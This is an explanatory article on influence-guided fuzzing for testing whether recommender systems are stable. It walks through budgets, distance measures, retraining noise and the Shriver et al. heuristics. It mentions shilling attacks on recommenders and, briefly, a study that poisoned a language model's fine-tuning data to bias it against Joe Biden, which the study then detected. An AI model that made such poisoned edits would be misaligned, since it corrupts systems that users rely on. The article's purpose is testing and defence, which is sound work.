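# Influence-guided fuzzing of machine-learning systems: using surrogate models to find small changes with large effects

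## What influence-guided fuzzing is and why random search falls short

Influence-guided fuzzing is a method for testing machine-learning systems. The tester builds a fast, approximate model of the relationships a system has learned from its data, uses that model to predict which small changes would disturb the system most, and then tries those changes on the system itself. Shriver, Elbaum and colleagues (2019) named the method in *Evaluating Recommender System Stability with Influence-Guided Fuzzing* and tried it on recommender systems, which choose the films, products or news stories to show a person.

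Developers can use the method to check whether a small change in training data would greatly change a system's output. Suppose a film recommender is trained on 100,000 ratings, which change daily as users add new ones, click the wrong star or delete their accounts. If altering ten ratings could change what a large share of users see, the recommender is unstable. Shriver and colleagues use that word for a system whose recommendations change a great deal when its training data changes a little, whether or not their quality suffers. People stop trusting a system whose advice changes for no visible reason. The stakes are higher for recommenders that suggest drugs that are safe to combine with an existing prescription.

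The obvious test, changing a few ratings at random and retraining the system, tends to make the system look more stable than it is.

### Fuzzing and its loop

Fuzzing, or feeding a program strange inputs to see whether it breaks, began as a project in a graduate operating-systems class at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, which still hosts the assignment sheet from autumn 1988. The journal article followed in December 1990. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) report in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* that one of them was working from home during a storm when noise on the telephone line added stray characters to his commands, which crashed ordinary system programs. The three then wrote a random character generator and used it to test 88 utilities across seven versions of UNIX. Roughly a quarter to a third of the utilities on each version crashed or hung. They deliberately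 used a coarse definition of failure, counting only crashes and infinite loops, and did not check whether a program's output was right.

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes the general procedure as a loop. A fuzzer picks a configuration, generates test cases, runs the program on them, applies a "bug oracle" (a rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure), updates its configurations based on the results, and decides whether to continue. A purely random fuzzer skips the update, so it doesn't use earlier results to choose later tests.

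Most later work has gone into improving the guesses. One improvement is mutation, which makes small changes to a valid input. The Fuzzing Book's *Mutation-Based Fuzzing* illustrates the gain with a program that accepts web addresses. A string of random printable characters begins with "http://" about once in 75 trillion (96⁷) tries. Starting from a valid 38-character address, a mutator that inserts, deletes or alters one character at a time turns "http" into "https" about once in 11,000 tries. Coverage guidance adds feedback by keeping a mutant for further mutation if it made the program execute code that no earlier input had reached.

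Search-based fuzzing goes further and gives every candidate a numerical score, its fitness, for how close it comes to a goal. In an example from The Fuzzing Book's *Search-Based Fuzzing*, the goal is a pair of numbers satisfying x = 2(y + 1). The pair (274, 153) misses by 34. One of its eight neighbours, (275, 152), misses by 31, so the search moves there and repeats. This method, called hill climbing, works when the scores improve steadily towards the goal. It gets stuck at a local optimum, a point with no better neighbour. The usual remedy is to restart somewhere else.

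Blind random testing can still find bugs at a respectable rate. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) treats the rate at which uninformed mutation finds bugs as the baseline that three decades of guided fuzzing have tried to multiply. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, ran the classic random tools and AFL++, a modern coverage-guided fuzzer, on human-written and AI-written versions of ten Linux utilities. Of the 24 distinct failures they found, AFL++ exposed 17 and the random tools 11. Seven crashes appeared only under the random tools, although three of those were in the file viewer `less`, for which the study lists no AFL++ results.

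Random fuzzing works well on programs that take little compute to run and can fail in many ways, but a learned system may have neither property.

### Two places to make a change

A tester can perturb a learned system through its training data or through the inputs it receives once trained.

To fuzz the training data, a tester adds, deletes or edits records, retrains the system and compares the new outputs with the old. This tests the whole system, including its training procedure, and each trial requires a full training run. A single edited record can also affect the answers every user gets.

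To test a model by changing its inputs, the tester alters an image or a sentence, runs the model once and checks whether the answer changes. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes how ordinary fuzzing carries over to this setting. The tester starts from seed inputs, mutates them, measures how much of the model's range of behaviour the mutants exercise, and uses that measurement to choose the next seeds, until coverage reaches a target or the computing budget runs out. Since each trial is one run of the model, thousands of trials may be feasible. Each trial shows only a local effect, because altering an input leaves the trained model unchanged and affects only the answer to that input.

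In both settings the crash-or-hang rule catches very little. A recommender whose training data includes one odd rating will still produce a normal-looking list of ten films. The tester therefore needs a differential oracle, a rule that compares the outputs before and after the change and reports a failure when the difference exceeds a threshold.

### How recommenders turn ratings into recommendations

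The ratings form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, and the recommender predicts which of them would hold high ratings. Three common designs do this differently, so the same added rating can do a lot of damage in one and almost none in another.

A user-based recommender finds users whose past ratings are similar to a given user's and suggests what they liked. The version that Shriver and colleagues tested measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between two users' lists of ratings. An extra rating changes how similar the user who gave it is to other users, which affects the recommendations that both that user and others receive.

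An item-based recommender compares columns, suggesting films whose ratings resemble those of films the user has already liked. Sarwar (2001) explains that this design leaves the system less to compute while a user waits, because relationships between items stay fairly constant, whereas searching a large population for similar users is slow. In this design, an extra rating changes how similar one film is to others.

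Matrix factorisation does not compare rows or columns directly. It assigns each user u a short list of numbers pᵤ and each item i a list qᵢ of the same length, and predicts the rating as their inner product:

predicted rating = pᵤ · qᵢ = pᵤ₁qᵢ₁ + pᵤ₂qᵢ₂ + … + pᵤₖqᵢₖ

Training adjusts all these numbers until the predictions fit the known ratings. Each position in the lists is a latent factor. According to *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009), a factor may correspond to something like quirkiness or depth of character development, or to nothing a person could name. FunkSVD, the factorisation method in the 2019 experiments, learned 25 factors. An extra rating directly affects one user's numbers and one film's numbers, but because the system fits all the numbers together, it can also change those of users who have never seen the film.

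### Counting the possible changes

The 2019 experiments used MovieLens 100k, a public dataset of film ratings. GroupLens, the University of Minnesota research group that collected it, lists 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Consider the smallest possible change, the addition of one rating. The tester has to choose a user, a film and a value:

943 × 1,682 × 5 = 7,930,630

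Shriver and colleagues give the number of possible additions as 8 million. This is slightly too high, because a user who has already rated a film cannot add a rating for it. Excluding the 100,000 user-film pairs that already have ratings leaves about 7.4 million valid additions. Retraining took them a little over two minutes. At two minutes a trial, testing every valid addition would take about 28 years on one machine.

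A thousand machines would cut the 30 years to 11 days, so a company with enough hardware could check every possible addition of one rating to a dataset this small. But no amount of hardware could check every set of ten additions. Shriver and colleagues put the number of ways to add k ratings at no less than 10⁶ᵏ, which is 10⁶⁰ for ten ratings. Counting the sets exactly, ignoring order and excluding occupied cells, gives about 10⁶². MovieLens 100k is also tiny compared with commercial datasets, which have hundreds of millions of records.

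Random search tests a sample of the possible changes instead of all of them, and its success depends on how rare the damaging ones are. If a fraction p of all changes is damaging, N random trials find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p were 1 in 10,000, a hundred trials, which take a little over three hours of retraining, would have a 1% chance of success. Reaching 95% would take about 30,000 trials, or six weeks. A developer who stopped after the first hundred would probably have found no damaging change, even though hundreds of possible single additions to the dataset would do the damage.

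Larger sets make the sampling problem worse, and not only because there are more of them. Ten ratings may do most harm when they all fall on the same user or the same film, but random selection scatters them and in effect never tests such concentrated changes. After the first rating lands on a user, each of the other nine has a 1 in 943 chance of landing on the same one, so all ten coincide about once in 6 × 10²⁶ draws.

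Hill climbing does not solve the problem either, at least when every score has to come from the target. The search for x and y had only eight neighbours to score before each step, but a search over added ratings has millions, and scoring each one means retraining the recommender.

### Surrogates and the access they need

A surrogate model lets the tester avoid running every candidate change on the target system. It is an approximation of the target that is faster to run and good enough to rank candidates, though it may be wrong about any one of them. The tester scores a large number of changes on the surrogate, then runs only the most promising on the target. This final check is essential because the surrogate's scores are only predictions. If a hundred changes remain, the retraining takes a little over three hours, the same as for a hundred random trials, but each trial now tests a change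 that the surrogate predicts will have a large effect.

Surrogates differ in what they approximate and in what the tester must be able to see:

- An influence model, the kind used in 2019, scores users, items, attributes or rating values by their apparent effect on the recommendations, and needs the training data and the system's outputs.
- A dependency graph links each training record to the others it can affect, so that the tester can start with the records that reach furthest; building it takes the training data.
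- An influence function estimates how a fitted model would shift if one training record counted for slightly more or less, which requires the training data and the model's gradients (the rates at which its error changes as its internal numbers change).
- For inputs to a trained model, the tester can rank possible changes by how sharply the output responds to each, using gradients where they are available and output scores where they are not.
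- A stand-in model learns to imitate the target from examples of its answers, and the tester searches the imitation instead, which can work with nothing more than permission to send queries.

Software testers usually classify such methods by how much of a program's internals they observe. In the terms that Manès and colleagues use, a black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs, a white-box fuzzer analyses the internals, and a grey-box fuzzer uses partial information such as code coverage. Learned systems are harder to classify because a tester may have access to the data but not the model, or the reverse. Shriver and colleagues treat the recommendation algorithm as a black box in part of their work, yet their method requires permission to read and edit the entire training set. A company that licenses a closed recommender and trains it on its own customers' ratings has access to the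 data but not the algorithm. An outsider who can only use the finished website has neither and must rely on queries.

### Testing for instability and promoting one item

Searching for small changes with large effects uses some of the same techniques as planning an attack. Recommender researchers have long studied shilling attacks, in which someone creates fake accounts whose ratings push a chosen product up or down users' recommendation lists. Shilling is a form of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data.

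Shilling attacks and stability tests, however, differ in their goals and in what they may change. A shilling attacker tries to move one particular item in a chosen direction, while a stability test measures how far recommendations move across all users, in any direction. The attacker must also work through new accounts, each with enough ratings to affect the recommendations. Shriver and colleagues cite an earlier shilling study that added between 25 and 100 fake users, with 3,404 ratings each, to a dataset of almost a million ratings, enlarging it by 8% to 34%. Their own tests edit the ratings of existing users and items and keep the total under 1%. A developer can make such edits freely but an outside attacker normally cannot, although accidents and ordinary turnover can have much the same effect.

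For this reason, neither kind of test can replace the other. An attack that puts one product in tenth place on every user's list changes only one entry in ten, so a stability test with a threshold on average change could easily miss it. Conversely, every attempt to promote a chosen film might fail, yet the recommender might still reshuffle half its lists when one prolific user leaves.

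## Setting the size of the change and measuring its effect

Whether a recommender passes a stability test depends on how much data the tester changes, how the tester compares the recommendation lists before and after, and how large a difference counts as a failure. The tester should choose all three before the search starts. A search tries many changes and keeps those with the largest effects, so anyone who picks the measure afterwards can often find one that gives the result they wanted.

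### The budget and the allowed changes

Shriver and colleagues let a tester add, remove or change ratings. They tried perturbation budgets of 1, 10 and 100 ratings, which are 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of MovieLens 100k. They say they picked the upper limit of 100 arbitrarily.

The number of possible edits depends on the operation. In this dataset, there are about 7.4 million ways to add one rating, but only 400,000 ways to change one (each rating has four other possible values) and 100,000 ways to remove one. At two minutes per retraining, one machine could test all 100,000 removals in about 139 days. Additions can also alter rarely rated films far more than removals can. A film with two ratings can gain 941 more but lose only those two.

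The method assumes that the changes could really happen. A tester can check this partly by comparing the budget with ordinary traffic. Users supplied the 100,000 MovieLens ratings over eight months, or roughly 400 a day, so even the largest budget amounts to about six hours of normal use. The way the changes are distributed also has to be plausible. One person could add ten ratings in an evening, since every user in the dataset has rated at least 20 films. A hundred new ratings for one obscure film are less plausible, because more than a tenth of the 943 users would have to rate it at about the same time. A tester with access to the logs can count how often a single user or film has gained or lost that many ratings between two retrainings, and use those counts to cap the modification sets.

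### Measuring the distance between two lists

TopOut, a measure that Shriver and colleagues introduced, checks whether a user's former top recommendation has disappeared from the new list:

TopOut(R, R′) = 1 if r₁ is not in R′, and 0 otherwise

Here R and R′ are the user's top-k lists before and after the change, and r₁ is the first item in R. The top item should be among the hardest to remove from the list, so its disappearance suggests that the list changed a lot.

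Jaccard similarity compares the whole lists but ignores their order. It divides the number of items the lists share by the number of distinct items in both together:

J(R, R′) = |R ∩ R′| / |R ∪ R′|

Suppose a user's list changes from A, B, C, D, E to B, C, D, E, F. TopOut is 1, the worst possible score, because A, the first item, has dropped out of the list. But the two lists share four of six distinct items, so their Jaccard similarity is 4/6, or 0.67, which looks like a mild change.

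Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes order into account. At each depth d, it computes the agreement A_d, the proportion of the first d items that the two lists have in common. It then combines these values, with more weight on the top:

RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

In rank-biased overlap, a small persistence p puts nearly all the weight on the first few places, and a p close to 1 spreads it further down (Corsi and Urbano, 2024, *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*). The measure sums over infinitely many places, but a recommender shows only five or ten items. If the tester stops the sum at five places with p = 0.9, two identical lists score 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024) divides the truncated sum by 1 − pᵏ, where k is the number of places, so that identical lists score 1. The table applies that version, with k = 5 and p = 0.9,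 to three possible replacements for the list A, B, C, D, E.

| New list | TopOut (1 = top item lost) | Jaccard (1 = same items) | RBO (1 = same list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, E, F | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| A, F, G, H, I | 0 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| E, D, C, B, A | 0 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The second list keeps only A, which TopOut scores as no change. RBO gives it nearly the same score as the first list, because with these settings losing only the top item changes the score about as much as losing everything below it. Only RBO detects the reversal in the last row. The right measure depends on how people use the list. The top item matters most for a music service that automatically plays the first recommendation, while Jaccard similarity is a better fit for a page that shows ten films in a grid. The choice may matter less when the tester averages over many users. Shriver and colleagues report that Jaccard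 and TopOut gave similar results in their experiments.

Ties can distort any of these scores. If several items have the same predicted rating and the system orders them at random, the list may change even though the predictions have not. Ordering them by item number instead inflates the similarity, because tied items then appear in the same order in both lists. Corsi and Urbano found ties in 77% of the sets of web-search results they examined. One of their remedies averages the agreement over every possible ordering of the tied items.

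### Turning distances into a verdict

Before the differential oracle can apply its threshold, it has to turn the distances for all users into one number. In the form that Shriver and colleagues use, the system passes if

f{d(Rᵤ, R′ᵤ) for every user u} < δ

where d is the distance between a user's two lists (for Jaccard or RBO, 1 minus the similarity), f is the function that combines the distances, and δ is the threshold. They used the mean for f. With TopOut, the mean is simply the share of users who lost their top recommendation. If δ is 5%, a recommender with 943 users passes as long as no more than 47 of them do.

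The mean is the same whether those 47 users are scattered across the service or make up most of its Welsh-speaking audience. A tester who cares about the difference can compute the mean for each group and take the largest, or use a high percentile instead of the mean.

No single threshold δ suits every system, so Shriver and colleagues suggest deriving it from experience. The tester measures the current system's instability as a baseline, then looks for departures from it as the system or its data change. Suppose the last five versions of a film service had instability scores between 1.2% and 2.0% under the same budget and measure, and users accepted all of them. With a threshold of 3%, the tester would accept ordinary variation between versions and flag a new one that scored 6%.

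A threshold based on earlier versions can only show that a system has become worse. If those versions were all unstable, another unstable one will pass, so a drug recommender needs a limit based on the harm a changed recommendation could do. The comparison also requires running the same search on every version. A better search will find more damaging changes even in an unchanged system, so a tester who improves the search must rerun it on the old versions to get a fair baseline.

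### Why accuracy cannot serve as the measure

Instability does not always lower accuracy, so the accuracy figures developers already track may not reveal it. Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, trained recommenders to predict the next item a user would choose, then changed one randomly chosen interaction in the training data and retrained them with everything else the same. The rank lists changed for all users, including those with no connection to the altered interaction.

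Mean reciprocal rank, a common accuracy score, can miss most of this. It divides 1 by the position of the item the user actually chose next and averages the result over the test cases. An item in first place scores 1 and an item in fourth place scores 0.25. Training pushes that item towards the top both times, and the rest of the list can change without affecting the score.

Oh and colleagues attribute the wider disruption to the sequence of training updates. The altered interaction changes one update to the parameters, which all users share. Every later update starts from slightly different parameter values, and the differences accumulate until the representations of users and items throughout the system have changed. Their search method, CASPER, uses this effect to find records that do more damage when altered than randomly chosen ones.

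Models trained on the same data can also have similar accuracy but give very different results. In *From Benchmarks to the Bench*, Qiu, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model three times to predict which drug molecules act on which proteins, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. Average precision, an accuracy score, stayed between 0.908 and 0.922. But when each version picked ten candidate molecules for a protein, any two versions agreed on only 2.2 of them on average, compared with about 0.2 for two random picks of ten from the catalogue of 468 molecules. Ties did not cause the disagreement, since breaking them differently within one model left about 9.94 of the ten candidates unchanged.

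Changing the seed would have changed most of the molecules a laboratory tested, but none of the three versions was clearly better at finding active molecules in the laboratory measurements that Qiu and colleagues checked.

Developers can also stabilize a recommender's rank lists by fine-tuning it to preserve them under simulated perturbations. *FINEST* (Oh, Ustun and McAuley, 2024) did this with no loss in next-item accuracy.

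### Retraining noise

The three drug models disagreed even though their training data were identical. If a tester had also deleted a record between two of those runs, they could easily have blamed the deletion for the disagreement.

Retraining noise has several sources. Most neural networks start from random parameters and train on their data in a random order, and some low-level software adds small rounding differences. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested these sources one at a time by training an image classifier 100 times for each. Each source had nearly the same effect. When they varied everything at once, two trained networks gave different answers on 10.7% of test images on average. When they fixed everything and changed one starting parameter by the smallest amount the computer could represent, the networks still disagreed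 on 10.6%.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a similar result for a different network. Multiplying one parameter by 1.001 produced 5.14% disagreement, compared with 5.19% for entirely new seeds. But in short training runs, the change had a much smaller effect than new seeds did. The effect also depends on the type of model. When Summers and Dinneen repeated their one-bit change on linear models, no test predictions changed.

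The 2019 recommender experiments may contain some of this noise. With LightFM, one of the four recommenders tested, ten random additions removed the top film from 1.15% of users' lists and a hundred removed it from 1.09%. For the other three, a hundred additions had at least ten times as much effect as ten did. The lack of any increase for LightFM suggests that retraining, rather than the added ratings, caused most of the change. The study reports no control for random seeds, which could have tested this explanation.

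Some systems are noisy even without retraining. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), researchers gave language models each of 50 shopping prompts 30 times within a day. The Jaccard similarity between the sets of recommended products averaged 0.50 to 0.61.

A tester can handle the noise by fixing every seed, so that the runs before and after the perturbation make the same random choices. Even then, deleting a record can shift all the later ones into different training batches. Summers and Dinneen note that cuDNN, a widely used library for running neural networks on graphics chips, has no seed to set, so the tester has to switch off its random behaviour, which slowed their training by about 15%.

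With perfect control, any remaining difference must come from the perturbation. But in a network as sensitive as the one in the one-bit experiments, almost any edit would change the course of training, and the final difference could be as large as the difference between two seeds. A single pair of runs cannot show whether this rating matters more than others, or whether the edit would have the same effect under another seed.

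The alternative is to retrain many times on unchanged data, measure how much the outputs differ, and subtract that baseline from the difference measured after a perturbation. If retraining on unchanged data changes the top film for 4% of users on average, and retraining with ten added ratings changes it for 5%, the estimated effect of the ratings is one percentage point.

The tester needs several retrainings for each estimate. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes averaging over five or more retrainings as common practice in research on training records. Five retrainings for each of a hundred modification sets on MovieLens 100k would take about 17 hours. Repeats are necessary even with many users, because all 943 users' lists from one retraining share the same random choices and so have correlated errors.

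Subtraction gives an average effect but does not show which users' lists changed because of the perturbation. It also works poorly when the noise is high. If two unperturbed runs share only two of ten recommendations, a damaging change cannot reduce the overlap much further. A perturbation may also change the spread of outcomes without changing their average, which subtraction would miss. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) addresses this last problem by treating the trained model as a random draw from a distribution and examining how each record affects the whole distribution, including its variance.

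Testers with enough compute can combine the two approaches. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of deleting single records from a small language model's training data. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 more with one record missing from each, making 2,550 runs. Each deletion reduced the record's original batch from eight records to seven, so that later batches stayed the same. This shows what a deletion does under each seed and how much the effect varies between seeds.

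The effect of one training record may be too small to detect. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found that noise from initial parameters and batch composition was often larger than this effect. A record had a consistent effect on a prediction only in rare cases.

### Why a mean cannot rank records

Enough retraining gives a tester a distribution of effects for each record, but ranking records by their mean effects can fail to distinguish a consistent effect from an occasional one. In an example from *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025), deleting either of two records raises a model's accuracy by 0.1% on average. One deletion raises it by 0.1% every time, while the other raises it by 1% in only one training run out of ten.

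Which record is more influential depends on how the developer will use the model. A developer who will retrain once should delete the first record, since the gain is certain. If the developer will train many models and keep the best, deleting the second is better, because with ten runs there is a 65% chance that at least one gets the full 1% gain.

Panda and colleagues instead define influence with a hypothesis test. They imagine training many times with a record and many times without it, then trying to tell from a test score whether the run included the record. The easier this is, the more influential the record. Each decision rule has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate, and plotting one against the other across rules gives a curve for each record. When two records' curves cross, as in the example, neither record is definitely more influential than the other.

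Records can be ranked again under an additional assumption, that training consists of many similar small updates. Panda and colleagues prove that, as the number of updates grows, the curve approaches the one for two bell-shaped distributions of equal width. The distance between their centres then gives a single number for the record's influence, which can be used for ranking. The lopsided effect in the two-record example would not arise in that limit, so the ranking is only as good as the approximation for the model being studied.

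Comparing distributions can reveal records that an average misses. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on data that included instructions written to make it more negative about Joe Biden. One subtle instruction scored 0.04 under a method that averages its effect over training. Their own method gave it a score of 2.64 and placed it among the top 10% of records, because the instruction had a strong effect at a few points in training.

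The same applies to modification sets in a stability test. One set might raise instability by one percentage point in every run, while another raises it by ten points in one run out of ten. A service that retrains every night would see that ten-point increase about three times a month. The tester should report how often a set exceeds the threshold as well as its mean effect.

### Competing definitions of stability

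All the tests so far count any large change in output as instability, even if the new data justified the change. Adomavicius and Zhang (2012), in *Iterative Smoothing Technique for Improving Stability of Recommender Systems*, define instability more narrowly. They call a recommender stable if its predictions stay the same when the new ratings exactly match its earlier predictions.

Their test has two phases. They train the system on the known ratings and predict all the missing ones. Then they add a random selection of those predictions to the data as if users had really given those ratings, retrain, and compare the remaining predictions with the original ones. The score is the root mean squared shift:

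RMSS = √( Σ (P₁ − P₂)² / n )

P₁ and P₂ are the predictions for the same user and item in the first and second phases, and n is the number of such pairs. On Netflix film ratings, which run from one to five stars, a user-based recommender had a shift of 0.47 stars, even though the added ratings should have given it no new information.

This definition separates instability from learning. Under the broader definition of Shriver and colleagues, a recommender scores worse for responding to ten unexpected one-star ratings, even though its users may want it to respond. But real users often contradict a system's predictions, and a test that adds only ratings that agree with those predictions cannot show how the system handles this.

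The two definitions can give different results for the same system. Adomavicius and Zhang mention a simple rule that predicts every missing rating as the average of the user's known ones. It is perfectly stable by their definition, because adding ratings equal to the average leaves the average unchanged. But if a user has given 20 films four stars each, ten new one-star ratings lower every prediction for that user from 4 to 3. Perfect stability also doesn't make the rule a good recommender, since it is less accurate than more sophisticated methods in most settings.

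RMSS also differs in that it compares predicted ratings, not lists. If every prediction rises by half a star, the lists stay the same, while tiny shifts can reorder films whose predictions are close. *Classification, Ranking, and Top-K Stability of Recommendation Algorithms* extends the consistency definition to rankings and top-k lists, which makes it easier to compare with the tests above.

Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, define stability as the ability to retain old patterns after retraining. They trained one model on a year of book reviews and another on that year plus the next, with half of the second year's books relabelled to look like unfamiliar items. They tested both models on held-out reviews from the first year and calculated stability as 1 minus the drop in accuracy from the older model to the newer one.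 A user-based recommender scored 1.038, a matrix-factorisation method 0.989 and a neural network 1.008. A score above 1 means that the extra year of data improved predictions about the first year.

The accuracy measure was the share of users whose held-out book appeared among their top 20 recommendations. A recommender with a score of 1 could replace the other 19 books on every list without changing its score.

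## Inferring an influence model from a recommender's outputs

After fixing the budget, the distance measure and the threshold, the tester has to decide which ratings to change. Every recommendation algorithm relies on an assumption about what affects what, such as that similar users share tastes. Training turns that assumption into internal tables of numbers, which are usually hard to access and interpret. Shriver and colleagues conjecture that a tester can choose which ratings to change without these tables, by comparing the system's input ratings with its recommendations.

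The inputs are the training ratings, every user's top-k list, and any item attributes in the dataset, such as film genres. The resulting influence model is a list of scores.

### Four scores

Let Nᵤ be the set of items user u has rated, and let Rᵤ be the user's top-k list. For any set S, |S| is the number of elements in S.

User influence is the number of other users whose lists contain at least one item that u has rated:

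UserScore(u) = |{v ≠ u : Rᵥ ∩ Nᵤ is not empty}|

If many people's lists contain films that u rated, u's ratings probably helped to put them there.

Item influence is the number of users who have rated the item and who receive at least one recommendation:

ItemScore(i) = |{v : i ∈ Nᵥ and Rᵥ is not empty}|

The intuition is that widely rated items affect more of what the system learns. But recommenders normally give every user a list, and in that case an item's score is just the number of ratings it has. Two very different recommenders trained on the same data will then have identical item scores.

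Attribute influence is the number of places, across all the lists, that go to items with the attribute:

AttributeScore(a) = |{(v, i) : i ∈ Rᵥ and i has attribute a}|

If comedies take up a large share of the recommendations, being a comedy presumably helps a film.

Rating influence is the number of different recommended items whose average rating lies within a small tolerance ε of the value r:

RatingScore(r) = |{i : i is on some list and |r − mean(i)| ≤ ε}|

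Shriver and colleagues concede that this score is less intuitive than the others. If many recommended films have average ratings close to five stars, such an average probably helps a film get recommended, and moving it away from five may stop the film from being recommended. They set ε to 0.05, which generally produced the most instability of the values they tried, so a tester with different data may need a different value.

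The tolerance is so narrow that, with whole-number ratings, the five windows together cover only a tenth of the scale from 1 to 5. A film that averages 4.3 stars does not count towards any value. Films with few ratings are more likely to fall inside a window. For example, a film with fewer than 20 ratings can average at least 4.95 only if every rating is a five.

Shriver and colleagues call these four formulas influence functions. They are simple counts, unrelated to the gradient-based influence functions of statistics.

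The formulas also apply outside film. In a system that suggests drugs to combine safely with a prescription, the prescription is the user, the drugs are the items, and a rating records whether the prescription includes a drug. If the data record only the drugs that are included, every drug has the same average rating, so the rating score is useless, but the user and item scores still work.

### A worked example

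Suppose a film service has four users and five films, and recommends one film to each user.

| User | Ratings (stars) | Top recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 5, B 4, C 3 | D |
| 2 | A 5 | B |
| 3 | B 2, D 3 | A |
| 4 | D 3, E 2 | A |

A very simple user-based recommender would produce these lists. To predict a user's rating for a film, it averages the ratings from people who have rated at least one of the same films as that user. If none of them has rated the film, it uses the film's average rating across all users. It never recommends a film the user has already rated. For instance, users 1 and 2 have both rated A, and user 1 gave B four stars and C three, so B is ranked first on user 2's list.

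User 1 has rated A and B, which appear on the lists of users 2, 3 and 4, so user 1 scores 3. User 2 has rated only A, which is on two lists, so user 2 scores 2. User 3 also scores 2, through B on user 2's list and D on user 1's. User 4 scores 1, through D. Items A, B and D each score 2, and C and E each score 1.

For the other two scores, suppose A is a comedy, B a romantic comedy, C a drama, D a thriller, and E both a thriller and a drama. Comedy scores 3 because A appears twice on the lists and B once. Romance and thriller score 1 each, and drama scores 0. The average ratings are 5 stars for A, 3 for B, C and D, and 2 for E. The three recommended films are A, B and D, so a rating of 3 scores 2, a rating of 5 scores 1, and all other ratings score 0.

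### From scores to changes

Shriver and colleagues use six heuristics, each with a three-letter name, to turn the scores into edits. The first letter stands for the edit (add, remove or change), the second for whether the target is the most or least influential, and the third for the score (user, item, attribute or rating).

| Heuristic | Rule | Edit in the example | Left to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
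| AMU | Add ratings from the most influential user | User 1 rates D or E | Film, stars |
| RMU | Remove some of that user's ratings | User 1 loses the rating of A, B or C | Which rating |
| CMU | Change some of that user's ratings to the lowest value | User 1's rating of A, B or C drops to one star | Which rating |
| ALI | Add ratings to the least influential item | C or E, which tie, gains a rating | User, stars |
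| AMR | Add ratings to items whose average is near the most influential value | B, C or D gains a rating | Film within that group, user, stars |
| AMA | Add low ratings to the item with the most influential attributes | User 2 or 4 gives B one star | User |

AMU could get a new film considered for recommendation through a user whose ratings already affect many people's recommendations. RMU and CMU reduce that user's influence on existing recommendations. ALI could make a film with little influence more influential. AMR is meant to move a film's average rating away from the value that seems to get films recommended, but it can pick a film such as C, which has that average but is on nobody's recommendation list.

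AMA needs an extra step, because a film can have several attributes. Shriver and colleagues first convert each attribute's score into a rank-based one that can be negative:

AdjustedScore(a) = 2 × |{a′ : AttributeScore(a′) ≤ AttributeScore(a)}| − number of attributes

They then add up the adjusted scores for each film. In the example, comedy gets 2 × 4 − 4 = 4, romance and thriller get 2 each, and drama gets −2. The totals are 6 for B, 4 for A, 2 for D, 0 for E and −2 for C. With the raw scores, D and E would have tied at 1, but the adjustment lowers E's total because E is a drama. B comes first even though A is on twice as many lists, because B has two genres with positive scores and A has only one.

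Much of the outcome still depends on chance. If AMU adds a five-star rating of D for user 1, user 2's top film changes from B to D. User 1 gets E, because the system no longer recommends D to someone who has rated it. Half of the users then have a different recommendation. If AMU instead adds a one-star rating of E, no list changes. A tester therefore has to generate many modification sets with each heuristic.

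User 1's own list changed only because the new rating made D ineligible. An added rating can do this only to the user it is attributed to, so ten added ratings can change at most ten users' lists this way, or about 1% of the 943 users in MovieLens 100k. Any larger effect has to come from what the system learned.

AMU, RMU and CMU use the whole budget on one user, and ALI and AMA use it on one film. Only AMR varies both the user and the film. Random search almost never tries changes this concentrated on one user or film, which is one reason to expect guidance to help. But concentration makes some sets of changes less realistic. With a budget of 100, ALI adds 100 ratings to an obscure film at once, and RMU works only on a user with at least 100 ratings.

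### When the algorithm is unknown

A developer who knows that the system compares users can start with the user score, but someone testing a bought-in recommender may not know whether it does. For this case, Shriver and colleagues suggest a portfolio, which takes one change from each of several heuristics in turn until it has used up the budget. They used the four heuristics that add ratings: AMU, ALI, AMR and AMA. With a budget of ten, two of them supply three ratings each and the other two supply two each. With a budget of one, the portfolio uses only one heuristic.

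Splitting ten ratings among four heuristics may waste seven or eight of them if only one heuristic suits the system. Running each heuristic separately with all ten ratings avoids this and also shows which kind of influence matters, but takes four times as many retrainings. A portfolio that only adds ratings can also miss a system that is sensitive mainly to lost or altered ratings, so a tester may want to include RMU and CMU.

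### The procedure step by step

1. Train the target on the original ratings and save every user's top-k list.
2. Compute the influence scores from the ratings and the lists.
3. Choose a heuristic that suits the algorithm, or a portfolio if the algorithm is unknown.
4. Generate a modification set that uses the full budget. Reject any addition for a film the user has already rated, and any second edit to the same rating. This check matters most in a portfolio, where two heuristics can pick the same user and film.
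5. Apply the set to a fresh copy of the original data, retrain the target with the same settings, and save the new lists.
6. Measure the distance between each user's old and new lists, average the distances, and compare the result with the threshold.
7. Go back to step 4 and make new random choices. Shriver and colleagues generated 100 sets for every combination of heuristic, budget and recommender.
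8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 with random edits of the same kind and number, to provide the random baseline.

The tester should keep every set that crosses the threshold, because each one shows the developers exactly which ratings caused the damage. The developers can use these sets to adjust the algorithm, clean the data or decide when to retrain.

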